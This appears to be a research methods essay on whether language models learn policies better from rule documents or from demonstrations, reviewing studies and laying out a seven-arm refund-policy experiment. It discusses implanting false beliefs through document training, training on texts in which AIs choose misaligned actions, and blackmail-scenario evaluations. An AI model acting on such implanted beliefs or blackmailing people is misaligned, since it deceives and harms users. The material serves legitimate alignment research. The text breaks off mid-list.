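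For arguments over several turns, the experimenter can use a fixed script or have a second model play the customer. A script gives both arms the same words but can't respond to what the assistant says. A second model is harder to resist, but the quality of its arguments will vary. It should have the same instructions and number of turns for each arm, and no information about which arm it is facing.

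### Facts that survive an argument

Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet spend four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to convince Llama 3.3 70B that an invented fact was false. Models trained on documents containing the fact mostly kept believing it, and they often argued back with details from the documents. Models that had the fact only in their prompt often gave it up.

The document-trained models also resisted a system prompt that told them their developers had just fine-tuned them on something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompt lowered their belief in the false claims only slightly. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had no consistent effect either.

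Beliefs that contradicted basic science were much weaker, and whether they held depended on the question. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In some cases, models were also better at finding the falsehood when the prompt attributed the text to another model. An adversarial test that uses only one kind of challenge can therefore miss weaknesses.

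The scoring may make the beliefs look firmer than they were. A judge model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Suppose that after an argument, the model defends its belief in 40 of 100 conversations, gives way in 10 and hedges in 50. Discarding the hedged answers gives a score of 80%, although the model defended its belief in only 40%. A test of a refund policy should count hedging as a separate outcome, because an assistant that says it will "see what it can do" has not applied the policy.

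It's also unclear how well these results apply to rules. An opponent attacks a fact by arguing that it's untrue, but a customer can accept that the refund policy exists and still ask for an exception. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts, while many safety applications would involve values or norms. Their main robustness tests compared documents with prompting and with direct edits to the weights, so they don't show whether beliefs learned from chats would have held up as well.

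*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a related method that makes models take facts in the prompt more seriously by training them on documents that each follow a system message containing the relevant fact. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting beliefs did not withstand push-back over several turns as well as beliefs from ordinary document training. The prompt-based method also used less text per fact, about 200 to 500 documents, while each ordinary model trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

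Training on behaviour can also make a model resistant to pressure. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. They report that it improved on dozens of benchmarks and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, the model remained as responsive to helpful instructions as before, so it had not become resistant to every instruction. The study compared it with a baseline model, so it doesn't show whether training on documents about the same traits would have worked as well.

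### Dose curves for later training

How long a rule lasts depends on what the later training contains. A shop might later train its assistant on thousands of chats about delivery times. Those chats don't push the model towards different refund decisions, though the weights behind those decisions may drift. If the shop instead uses old chat logs in which staff sometimes refunded opened goods as a favour, a few of those logs could outweigh a lot of earlier text because they demonstrate a different rule. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding doesn't involve refunds, but it can change how the model reasons about any decision.

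A dose curve shows how much of an effect is left after increasing amounts of later training. Let *S*ₘ(*d*) be the score of a model trained on the rule after *d* units of later training, and let *S*꜀(*d*) be the score of a control model after the same later training. The remaining effect is

$$E(d) = S_m(d) - S_c(d),$$

and the half-dose is the smallest amount of later training that cuts the effect to half its original size:

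$$d_{1/2} = \min \{\, d : E(d) \le \tfrac{1}{2} E(0) \,\}.$$

The control has to go through the later training too, because that training may raise or lower every model's score. Comparing rule text with demonstrations requires a curve of scores over later training for each, so a matching demonstration-trained model has to receive the same later training as the document-trained model. Without that second model, a study can show that the effect of documents fades, but not whether the effect of demonstrations would have faded faster.

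### Unrelated chats and the animal-welfare study

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, included such a twin. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant answered compassionately. They then trained both copies on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals. The test, ANIMA, has 26 questions about situations that affect animals, and a judge model grades the answers on up to 13 criteria.

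| Unrelated training examples | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it was gone after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. If the advantage shrank linearly between the first two measurements, it halved after about 1,500 examples. If it shrank by the same proportion with each example, it halved after about 980. A measurement at 1,000 examples would help show which estimate is closer.

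Between the first and last rows, the gap closed because the document-trained model lost 24.6 points and the other model gained 11.3. The unrelated training evidently raised ANIMA scores by itself, perhaps by making the answers fuller or better organized. A third model, trained on the same unrelated chats but on neither kind of animal material, would show whether the 52% score still reflects any compassion from the earlier training.

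Such a model might also show that the question-and-answer pairs had taught little. In another of the study's experiments, a control trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8% on ANIMA, above the 40.4% of the model trained on compassionate answers. The two experiments may not be directly comparable. If they are, the twin had learned hardly any compassion that it could lose, so its steady score is weak evidence of how long the effects of demonstrations last.

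According to the study's abstract, the advantage of document training disappeared after 5,000 examples, but the conclusion describes document training as more robust to later fine-tuning than instruction training. The conclusion is right only in that the document-trained model was still ahead after 2,500 examples, even though it had lost 28.9 points by then and the instruction-trained model had lost none.

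The document-trained model also learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, about 27 times the 0.19 million in the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh therefore describe the result as a comparison of whole training methods. The documents were also far from a written rule, since they presented attention to welfare as something that capable institutions and AI systems do and never told the model to care about animals.

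In theory, the effects of training on documents should last longer because documents resemble pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work in which language models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining. The animal-welfare results do not fit this prediction, but the model was trained on only a few thousand documents, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, and this happened after its chat training.

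Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order may explain why *Alignment Pretraining* reported effects that survived later fine-tuning. However, they raise the point when discussing an experiment that they describe as starting from a base model, and unrelated supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion there too. Reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful answers, also unrelated, left the effect of the same documents largely in place.

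### A few conflicting examples

In Dispatch, the fictional shipping task, a small number of examples undid most of the documents' effect. After ambiguous demonstrations, the charter-trained GLM model chose the charter's crew in 90% of conflict cases. Baines and colleagues then repeated the demonstration stage, replacing 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the cheapest crew, not the charter's, was the right answer. Charter choices fell to 13%. When 164 examples favoured the charter instead, the cost-trained model's choice of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

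Baines and colleagues describe both results as reversals, but the cost-trained GLM model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew (46% to 38%). The difference between the two cases is clearer when the models are compared with controls. The next table shows the effect of the documents, measured as the percentage-point difference between the document-trained model and a control with the same demonstrations. It counts charter choices for charter documents and cheapest-crew choices for cost documents.

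| Model | Charter documents, no conflict | Charter documents, 2% conflict | Cost documents, no conflict | Cost documents, 2% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43 | 1 | 12 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32 | −5 | 37 | 6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 53 | 8 | 37 | 37 |

In five of the six comparisons, the conflicting examples removed most or all of the effect. In the cost-trained GLM model, they removed none of it. That model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%, but its control's rate fell from 55% to 9%, so the gap between them stayed at 37 points. Without the control, an experimenter would conclude that half of the documents' effect had gone. Each figure comes from one training run, so this case may not be a real exception.

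The controls, which were trained without any documents about the charter, also chose the charter's crew much more often when 164 of their demonstrations (2%) favoured the charter. The rate rose from 37% to 77% for the GLM control, from 43% to 85% for the Gemma 27B control, and from 22% to 65% for the Gemma 12B control. Training on charter documents and purely ambiguous demonstrations had brought the same three models to 90%, 75% and 65%. On clauses that the demonstrations covered, 164 examples therefore had about the same effect as tens or hundreds of millions of tokens of documents.

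So few examples can have such a large effect because the ambiguous ones don't favor either rule. Only the conflicting examples favor one, and the model can lower its loss on them by switching rules. A batch of 32 conversations contains fewer than one conflicting example on average, but these examples all push the model toward the same rule.

Examples that favour neither rule overall can also weaken the effect. In another run, 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured the cheapest crew. This mixture removed most of the benefit of the GLM documents in both directions. A company that trains on inconsistent old chat logs could weaken its policy training even if the mistakes cancel out. Adding more documents did little to protect the charter. Even with a billion tokens of documents, charter choices fell from 89% to 17%.

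The paper gives three figures for the size of the conflicting set: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The set has 164 conversations of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, or 49,200 to 196,800 tokens in total, so 45,000 is too low for complete conversations. The other two figures would roughly agree if 80,000 counts one training pass and 180,000 counts both, at 90,000 per pass. The number of conversations is the clearest measure of how much conflicting data the model was trained on.

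Dispatch doesn't measure how long a demonstrated rule lasts. It mixed the conflicting examples into the demonstration stage, so no model learned the charter from demonstrations before training on conflicting examples. To measure this, an experimenter could train the control on charter demonstrations until it matched the document-trained model at 90%. Both models would then train on 0, 20, 80, 160 and 640 conflicting examples in a separate stage.

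The repeated Model Spec experiments on company emails come closer, because they gave contrary answers to models with and without specification documents. Without contrary answers, misalignment was 61 points lower than in the original Qwen2.5-32B model with documents, and 23 points lower with demonstrations alone. With 2% contrary answers, those reductions shrank to 36 points and 2 points.

For the model trained on demonstrations alone, linear interpolation between those two figures gives a half-dose of about 1% contrary answers, or 110 conversations. The model also trained on documents lost its whole reduction at 20%, which gives a half-dose of roughly 5%, or 470 conversations, though it could be lower if the curve drops steeply just after 2%. Adding documents therefore seems to have made the trained behaviour more durable as well as stronger. The original model is an imperfect control because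 it never trained on contrary answers, so these figures may understate how much of the effect each model kept.

In Dispatch, the conflicting examples changed the model's choice of crew much more than its recall of the charter. The charter-trained GLM model with 2% cost-based examples answered questions about the charter, and recited it when asked how to choose a crew, about as well as the model without them. But it had become sensitive to price and chose the charter's crew much less often as that crew became more expensive, a change that testing only recall would have missed.

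### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Baines and colleagues also replaced the supervised demonstrations with reinforcement learning. They needed a model that could already reason reliably, so they trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public chat version. They then rewarded the combined model on assignments where the charter and the cost rule gave the same answer.

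When the models answered without written reasoning, the one trained on charter documents made the charter choice only about 8 percentage points more often than the control, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. The gap had been larger after supervised demonstrations. The main text gives this gap as 34%, but the full results list charter choices of 40% and 20%, a gap of 20 points. The charter model had also trained on more text, with 190 million tokens of charter documents compared with the control's 50 million tokens of unrelated text.

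With written reasoning, the charter model was moderately better than the control at following the charter before reinforcement learning. This advantage was slightly smaller after 256 steps. The model often mentioned the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, and still chose the cheapest crew.

Both the charter and the cost rule led to rewarded answers, so the rewards did not directly favour either one. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning the model already uses to reach a rewarded answer, and comparing prices is easier than working through the charter's tie-breaks. That may have been enough to favour the cost rule. The same could happen if a shop rewarded its assistant only on easy refund requests, where following the policy and pleasing the customer lead to the same decision.

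Anthropic's experiment with four starting models was more encouraging. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, although the experiment had no comparison model trained only on demonstrations. This doesn't contradict Dispatch, where reinforcement learning trained the model on the same decision on which the two rules compete. Training on other tasks might leave the learned values unchanged.

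OpenAI tested reasoning-focused training on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. It first trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) from *Alignment Pretraining* in which AIs choose an aligned action. It trained another on the same amount of text from that source in which AIs choose a misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

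The size of the remaining difference depended on the test. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were less similar to the documents. The two document-trained models scored similarly on most of the chat tests, and the averages for all three models did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent.

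OpenAI says the effect of the misaligned documents tends to disappear after reasoning training, but the multiple-choice results are less clear. The aligned model and the baseline changed little during reinforcement learning, while the misaligned model's scores rose and then fell, which suggests that the gap narrowed and later widened. These results fit an effect that weakens with distance from the documents better than one that fades steadily with more training.

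The three models may have differed little on the chat tests because all of them improved during reinforcement learning. Alignment scores rose on every chat test except the blackmail scenario, which was also the only one where training on aligned documents led to clearly better behaviour than training on misaligned ones. If reasoning training teaches every model to give better answers, it can hide the effect of the documents without erasing it. This doesn't explain one benchmark, on which the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents.

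Models trained on either kind of document had chat scores at least as high as the baseline's. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent for the model. The baseline had no extra text, so any gain could also come from more training in general. The study also didn't include a matching model trained on demonstrations, so we can't tell whether the effects of training on examples of good behaviour would have lasted better through the same reasoning stage.

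Jagadeesh and colleagues provide some evidence that training on behaviour can last. The Decoder reports that harmful fine-tuning eroded the traits they had trained with reinforcement learning less. The comparison was again with a baseline, and the study lacked a model trained on documents about the same traits. Putting such a model and theirs through identical harmful fine-tuning, starting from equal scores, would give the two dose curves that none of these studies has produced.

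## What each outcome measure shows

A dose curve can look very different depending on which score is plotted, because later training can change what a model does without changing what it recites. Studies of rule text and demonstrations use at least seven kinds of score, and each tends to give better results for the training method whose material it resembles.

| Measure | Refund example | What a high score establishes | What else could produce it | Route favoured by format |
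|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting the rule | "What is your returns policy?" | The model can reproduce the rule on request | Memorized sentences, or a common default such as 30 days | Rule text |
| Endorsing the rule | "Is it right to refuse refunds on opened goods?" | The model speaks in favour of the rule | A habit of sounding careful or agreeable | Rule text, especially if it gives reasons |
| Answering a question about a case | "Does the policy cover a sealed toaster after 25 days?" | The model can apply the rule when the question points to it | Guessing, or ruling out silly options | Rule text with worked cases |
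| Acting correctly on familiar cases | A customer returns a sealed kettle after 12 days | Reliable behaviour on cases like those in training | Memorized replies, or another rule that gives the same answers | Demonstrations |
| Acting correctly on conflict cases | A customer returns a sealed toaster after 25 days, which a "kettles only" rule would exclude | The model's choices fit one candidate rule better than the other | A preference from before training, or inability to apply the other rule | Demonstrations, if the cases look like the training chats |
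| Shift in token probability | "Sure" against "Sorry" as the first word | Training moved the model towards one reply | A general shift towards that word | Demonstrations, if their replies open with the scored words |
| Broad automated audit | One model plays hundreds of users and another grades the replies | Few failures in the situations covered | Good behaviour learned elsewhere, or recognition of the test | Usually demonstrations, because audits consist of chats and tool use |

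Persistence tests repeat one of these measures under pressure or after later training, so they have that measure's weaknesses too. The direction-adjusted effect is a probability measure with balanced signs, so a general shift towards one reply cancels out.

An experimenter can estimate the format advantage by testing every arm in two formats. The refund cases could appear once as customer chats and once as unfinished memos that the model completes with the clerk's decision. Suppose the rule-text model gets 60% right in chats and 80% in memos, while the demonstration model gets 90% and 65%. Then the ranking depends on the format. A shop that will use the assistant only in chats can reasonably go by the chat score, but a researcher can't use that score alone to decide which model learned the rule better.

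Endorsement is the weakest guide to behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions barely tracked the scores their behaviour received from human raters, model judges or automatic measures. One proposed explanation is that chat training teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making it behave like one.

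Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answer. Models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on constitution documents answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap persisted when the researchers added high-quality chats, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. For the refund policy, "What does the shop's assistant believe?" and "What do you believe?" should therefore count as separate questions.

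### Recalling a rule and acting on it

Berglund and colleagues tested how well models recalled the descriptions of invented chatbots, using 50 new prompts scored by keywords. Given enough data, even the smallest models reached the best possible recall, but they improved much less at acting on the descriptions. Some of that gap exists because the smaller models were worse at the tasks themselves, even when the prompt contained the instructions.

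Models often pass tests of recall when they fail tests of action, which makes recall a tempting measure. In another of their experiments, GPT-3-175B trained on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, along with unattributed descriptions that mostly agreed with one source. When asked about further chatbots, it gave the more reliable source's description 92–100% of the time. Early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable description were inconclusive. The experiment shows that a model can learn which source to repeat, but not that it will act on that source's descriptions.

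In the shipping study, the 2% of cost-based examples changed the charter-trained GLM model's choices far more than its recall. Baines and colleagues compared that model with the one trained only on ambiguous demonstrations, using four kinds of chat test:

- **Knowledge:** 14 multiple-choice questions on each of the seven clauses.
- **Recitation:** open questions about how the model would choose a crew.
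- **Leakage:** everyday problems, such as breaking a tie between two nurses, to see whether the charter's rules turned up there.
- **Endorsement:** dilemmas such as whether to give an order to the supplier a fairness policy favours or to a cheaper one.

The two models scored about the same on all four. On the knowledge test, this is compatible with their different hiring choices, because a clerk who always hires the cheapest crew can still correctly answer which of two crews the charter prefers. The endorsement result is more surprising, because both models favoured rules over profit at similar rates but then chose crews very differently. However, the dilemmas in the endorsement test were not about crews, and the conflicting examples may have taught a habit that applies only to shipping dockets.

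Anthropic's results seem to suggest the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues trained a series of models on different amounts and mixtures of constitution documents. Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on the blackmail test. The researchers concluded that the models had not simply memorized the text.

These findings are compatible because more document training can improve both recall and behaviour, even if better recall doesn't cause the better behaviour. The table shows how this could look for the refund policy.

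| Training | Recites the policy correctly | Decides refunds correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 documents | 40% | 50% |
| 4,000 documents | 65% | 62% |
| 16,000 documents | 85% | 72% |
| 16,000 documents, then 200 contrary chats | 84% | 30% |

Across the first four rows, recall and correct decisions are almost perfectly correlated. A straight line through those rows predicts about 71% correct decisions for the model in the last row, which recites the policy 84% of the time, but it gets only 30%. The contrary chats changed its decisions but not its recall, much as the cost-based examples did in the shipping study. Kutasov and colleagues saw a smaller gap between measures when reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not the open-ended scores. Recall can therefore serve as a quick check while a developer varies only the number of documents, but it becomes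 unreliable once another stage of training changes.

Training on demonstrations can produce the opposite result, improving behaviour while making recitation worse. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter. The training recipes were the model's own, with a substitute in place of each banned ingredient, and no prompt mentioned a rule.

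| Test | Before training | After demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists without any of the five | 4% | 90% |
| Banned ingredients named as ones it would avoid, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Names at least one banned ingredient when describing a professional chef's version | 93% | 36% |

The last row suggests that the model became less likely to write these words in any context. A recitation test requires exactly these words, so this model would lose points on one even if it had learned the rule. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed all five ingredients did not fix the problem.

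A separate question included the statement that the model had been trained to avoid certain ingredients. The untrained model, for which this was false, named at least one of the five ingredients in 65% of responses. After training on the demonstrations, the model did so in 19%. Any test of self-report needs an untrained model for comparison, because a leading question can produce a plausible answer without any training.

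Agarwal argues that the trained model still had access to its constraints, because its answers about what it would personally use predicted its behaviour with 88% accuracy. However, the same analysis puts the rate of avoiding garlic at only 19%, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five ingredients 90% of the time, so it is unclear which model the 88% describes.

### Knowing the rule but failing the task

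A wrong decision can come from misunderstanding the rule or from failing to carry it out. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by pairing each task with a multiple-choice question about its rule. The tasks involved operating computer programs or a simulated robot under unusual rules, such as a particular order for loading coloured blocks into a box. The agent got the rule from a text or video in its context, so the benchmark tests learning from the prompt rather than from training, but pairing tasks with questions would also work for a trained model.

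The agent answered the question in a separate branch of the conversation, after seeing the rule and before its first action. The answer never entered the branch in which it performed the task, so answering could not help it. On 37 computer tasks and 17 robot tasks, each with three versions of the rule shown on video, GPT-6 Astra had these scores:

| GPT-6 Astra | Rule question correct | Task completed |
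|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks | 97.3% | 57.7% |
| Robot tasks | 98.0% | 19.6% |

GPT-6 Astra rarely misidentified the rule, and it sometimes failed despite following it. In one robot run, it picked up the correct first block but gave up when it could not settle the block into its cell. In the benchmark's main test, about 27% of its failed computer runs earned partial credit for correctly completing rule-dependent steps. A refund test also needs to distinguish an assistant that politely grants a refund against policy from one that applies the policy by deciding to decline but then calls the wrong tool.

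The benchmark also has two controls that studies of training could copy. Without any rule, GPT-6 Astra completed only 5.4% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks, so little of its success came from guessing. Liu and colleagues also gave each task three rules that required different behaviour in the same situation. GPT-6 Astra completed 49%, 49% and 76% of the computer tasks under the individual rules, but only 38% under all three. A shop could train three copies of a model on policies with limits of 14, 23 and 30 days and count the cases that all three copies decide correctly. A copy that was right only because it relied on the familiar 30-day limit would then get no credit.

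Scores on familiar cases can also overstate what a model learns from demonstrations in particular. On 13 computer tasks, average success with video rules fell by 29.5 points when the researchers changed the situation shown in the video, while success with text rules hardly changed. Most of the drop came from the four weaker models, which fell from 84.6% to 46.2% and had apparently been copying the actions they saw. If training works similarly, a test that reuses the kettle and blender conversations will make fine-tuning on demonstrations look more effective than it is.

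When a model identifies the rule but still makes the wrong decision, more specific questions can help find the cause. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that such errors were the main source of failure for every strong system it tested as an agent. The causes varied between systems and situations, and included failing to combine facts, following irrelevant cues and choosing the wrong next step. For a refund case, the experimenter can ask the model separately for the limit, the purchase date and the condition of the box. If all three answers are right but the decision is wrong, the model failed to combine them or something else in the message swayed it. Removing the customer's complaints from the message would help tell these two causes apart.

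Questions that test knowledge and questions that test action should be asked in separate conversations. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) scored both within one answer, in which a model calculated the value of each option and then chose. The calculations identified the right option 89% of the time, but the model did not always choose the option it had calculated to be best. This method suits only comparisons that let the model write out its steps.

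### Succeeding without using the rule

In the experiment with an invented version of Python, the models solved more problems but used the held-out rules less. Baines and colleagues sorted coding problems by whether the reference solution used a held-out rule. After training on demonstrations of the other four rules, models solved more of the problems in both groups. Almost all the solutions worked around the held-out rules, for instance by multiplying two matrices with nested lists instead of the "@" sign. The researchers had first taken the improvement as a sign that the models were applying the held-out rules.

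The tests that targeted single rules gave different results. Gemma 4 12B used "@" in 94% of the relevant answers before demonstration training and in 2% after training on 1,024 examples. Any score based on whether the program worked would have improved.

A workaround doesn't necessarily break a rule. The "@" sign is optional, so a program without it is still correct. Capitalized operators are closer to a duty, though a programmer can often avoid needing one. Company policies also contain both permissions and duties. If a shop's policy allows store credit for opened goods, an assistant that never offers it hasn't violated the policy, and its customers may be satisfied for other reasons. Testing whether the assistant learned the permission requires cases where store credit is the only acceptable way to help.

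### How much cost a model accepts

A conflict case shows which rule a model follows at one price difference. In the shipping task, Baines and colleagues varied the premium, which is how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. Charter-trained models were sensitive to the premium when 2% of their demonstrations were cost-based. When the demonstrations were ambiguous or all favoured the charter, the models chose the charter's crew about equally often at every premium, so the sensitivity came from the cost-based examples.

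Suppose one model follows the charter in 90% of cases at any price, while another follows it in 60% when the charter's crew costs 10% more and in 5% when it costs twice as much. The gap is 30 points at the low premium and 85 at the high one, and a study that tests only one premium could report either figure. Plotting compliance against the premium also shows the premium at which a model stops following the rule half the time, which is a natural way to summarize the curve.

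A flat curve does not prove that the model is committed to the rule, because a model that can't work out the prices will also produce one. The researchers had to widen the price differences before the cheapest choice reliably stood out. Giving the same test to a model trained to choose by cost would check whether the prices were readable, since that model should always pick the cheapest crew.

For refunds, the cost of following the policy could be a future order that the customer threatens to cancel, worth 50, 500 or 5,000 dollars. If the assistant refunds opened blenders 5% of the time when the order is worth 50 dollars and 40% of the time when it is worth 5,000, it is trading off compliance with the policy against revenue. This test is especially useful for comparing two arms that score the same on ordinary requests.

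### Audits and model judges

Broad audits can reveal problems that a narrow test misses. For example, they showed that training on near-copies of Anthropic's blackmail scenarios did not improve behaviour elsewhere. But they are poor at detecting whether a model learned one rule. If 5 of an audit's 500 scenarios involve refunds, raising the success rate on those from 20% to 100% adds only 0.8 points to the average. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their assessment covers a finite set of failures, so a clean result does not rule out others.

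Audits and open-ended tests usually depend on a model to grade the replies, and that model may give one arm higher grades because of its style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the copies against each other.

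The score measures how far each judge favours the student trained on that judge's answers. For example, if a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher judges, its average win rate is 50%, and the 60% from its own teacher is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this percentage over the two students.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
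|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large for two pairs and nearly absent for the third, so an experimenter can't apply a standard correction. It was strongest for the smallest students, and Li and colleagues suggest that these learn mainly surface features such as format. It was also stronger on subjective questions. A judge might favour its own student because that student really is better by the judge's standards, so the scores don't show which judge was closer to the truth. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that such simple comparisons can mix bias with response quality, and that tasks with checkable answers help separate them.

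Comparisons of rule text with demonstrations are prone to this problem because the same strong model often writes the training replies and grades the test. If Claude writes the refund conversations, the model trained on them will learn Claude's phrasing, and a Claude judge may give that phrasing higher scores. The model trained on rule text may have been trained on just as much of Claude's prose, but in handbooks and memos that look less like the replies being graded.

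The best protection is to score something that needs no judge. In the shipping task, the model outputs a crew's name, which a program can check. For refunds, a program can read the final action from the shop's records. Where tone or reasoning matters, the experimenter can have judges from two model families score both arms. Suppose a Claude judge gives the demonstration arm 80% and the rule-text arm 70%, while a judge from another family gives them 74% and 73%. The gap is 10 points under the first judge and 1 point under the second. To find out which gap to believe, people can grade a random sample of the replies without knowing which arm each came from.

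## A complete experiment worked through

Suppose a household-goods shop wants an assistant to apply the twelve-rule policy below. The policy, budgets and scores in this example are illustrative.

| Rule | Text | Repetition that leaves it out of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers can return an item for 23 days after delivery | None |
| 2 | An item with a broken inner seal earns store credit instead of a refund | None |
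| 3 | Gifts have 41 days instead of 23 | 1 |
| 4 | Clearance items earn store credit | 1 |
| 5 | A torn outer carton does not count as a broken seal | 2 |
| 6 | The shop declines incomplete sets | 2 |
| 7 | A broken seal makes no difference if the item is faulty | 3 |
| 8 | The shop declines made-to-order items | 3 |
| 9 | An order that arrives more than a week late has 12 extra days | 4 |
| 10 | Returns worth over 600 dollars go to a manager | 4 |
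| 11 | A customer's fourth and later returns in a quarter earn store credit | 5 |
| 12 | Club members are exempt from rule 11 | 5 |

If several rules apply, declining overrides sending the request to a manager, which overrides store credit, which overrides a refund. This means a program can compute the correct outcome for any case.

The experiment trains every arm five times, leaving a different pair of rules out of the demonstrations each time so that one unusually easy rule can't decide the result. Rules 1 and 2 always have demonstrations because most cases depend on them. The rule text always states all twelve rules.

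### Seven arms

Each trained arm has a slot for documents and a later slot for conversations. Any slot an arm doesn't need is filled with unrelated material of the same length. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) built its control this way, replacing each synthetic document with ordinary text of equal length.

| Arm | Documents | Conversations | Compare with | Question answered |
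|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | Unrelated | Order tracking | – | Baseline for the other arms |
| Repeated rule text | The same policy page every time | Order tracking | Unrelated text | Does the bare text change decisions? |
| Paraphrased rule text | The policy in new words every time | Order tracking | Repeated rule text | Does varied wording help? |
| Demonstrations | Unrelated | Returns, decided correctly | Paraphrased rule text | Which form works better for the same processing? |
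| Demonstrations with reasons | Unrelated | The same decisions, with reasons | Demonstrations | Do reasons help? |
| Rule text plus demonstrations | The policy in new words every time | Returns, decided correctly | Demonstrations | What does rule text add? |
| Policy in the prompt | As in the first arm | As in the first arm | Paraphrased rule text | How much is lost by training on the policy instead of supplying it? |

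The last arm reuses the finished models from the first arm, which were never trained on the policy but can hold a conversation. Four of the arms (unrelated text, paraphrased rule text, demonstrations, and rule text plus demonstrations) also form a two-by-two design, so the experimenter can calculate the interaction between rule text and demonstrations.

Every reply is 60 tokens long and ends with a line that names an outcome. The order-tracking replies include this line too, because a model trained without it could fail the test on format alone. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, and found that 10%, 41% and 3% of answers lacked the requested final line. The experimenter should therefore count missing lines separately from wrong decisions.

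In the plain demonstrations, the rest of the reply covers practical matters, such as when the money will arrive. The version with reasons instead uses the same number of tokens to explain which facts decided the case. Those explanations contain some rule text, but none about the two held-out rules.

The other controls come from problems in earlier studies.

| Control | Study that shows the need for it |
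|---|---|
| Use unusual numbers that a model can't guess | Lampinen and colleagues, who used nonsense words |
| Train on identical copies as well as rewordings | Berglund and colleagues |
| Balance the outcomes, so that a general tendency to refuse gains nothing | Meinke and Evans |
| Have the same model write and revise all the replies, in the same number of steps | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Put loss on the same parts of every conversation | Slocum and colleagues |
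| Check every training answer by program, since 2% of errors (120 conversations) could undo the rule text | Baines and colleagues |
| Allow or forbid written reasoning in all arms alike | Cook and colleagues |
| Score the outcome line by program instead of using a model judge | *Preference Leakage* |
| Ask what the rule is in a separate conversation | *ICLWorld* |
| Give every arm some unrelated training at the end | Brazilek and Tidmarsh |

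### The starting model

Earlier research comparing prompting with fine-tuning shows why all arms need the same starting model. Most studies prompted large models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuned much smaller ones, such as RoBERTa-large with 350 million. Some concluded that prompting generalizes better to unfamiliar data. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with seven models from one family, giving both methods the same model and number of examples. The two methods then generalized about equally well. Fine-tuning a model with 6.7 billion parameters worked about as well as prompting one with 30 billion, so the earlier gap could have come from model size.

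For the returns policy, every arm starts from the same base model with 12 billion parameters. A much smaller model might show no effect, since Baines and colleagues found no effect of documents at 4 billion. Their results for Gemma 3 12B also help in choosing how many documents to use. With 1 million tokens of charter documents, the model followed the charter 3 points less often than its control. It was 10 points ahead with 5 million tokens, 31 points ahead with 19 million, and 43 points ahead with 50 million. A researcher who stopped at 1 million would have concluded that rule text does nothing, so this example uses 50 million.

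Each run has four stages:

1. **Documents:** 50 million tokens from the document slot, mixed with 50 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text.
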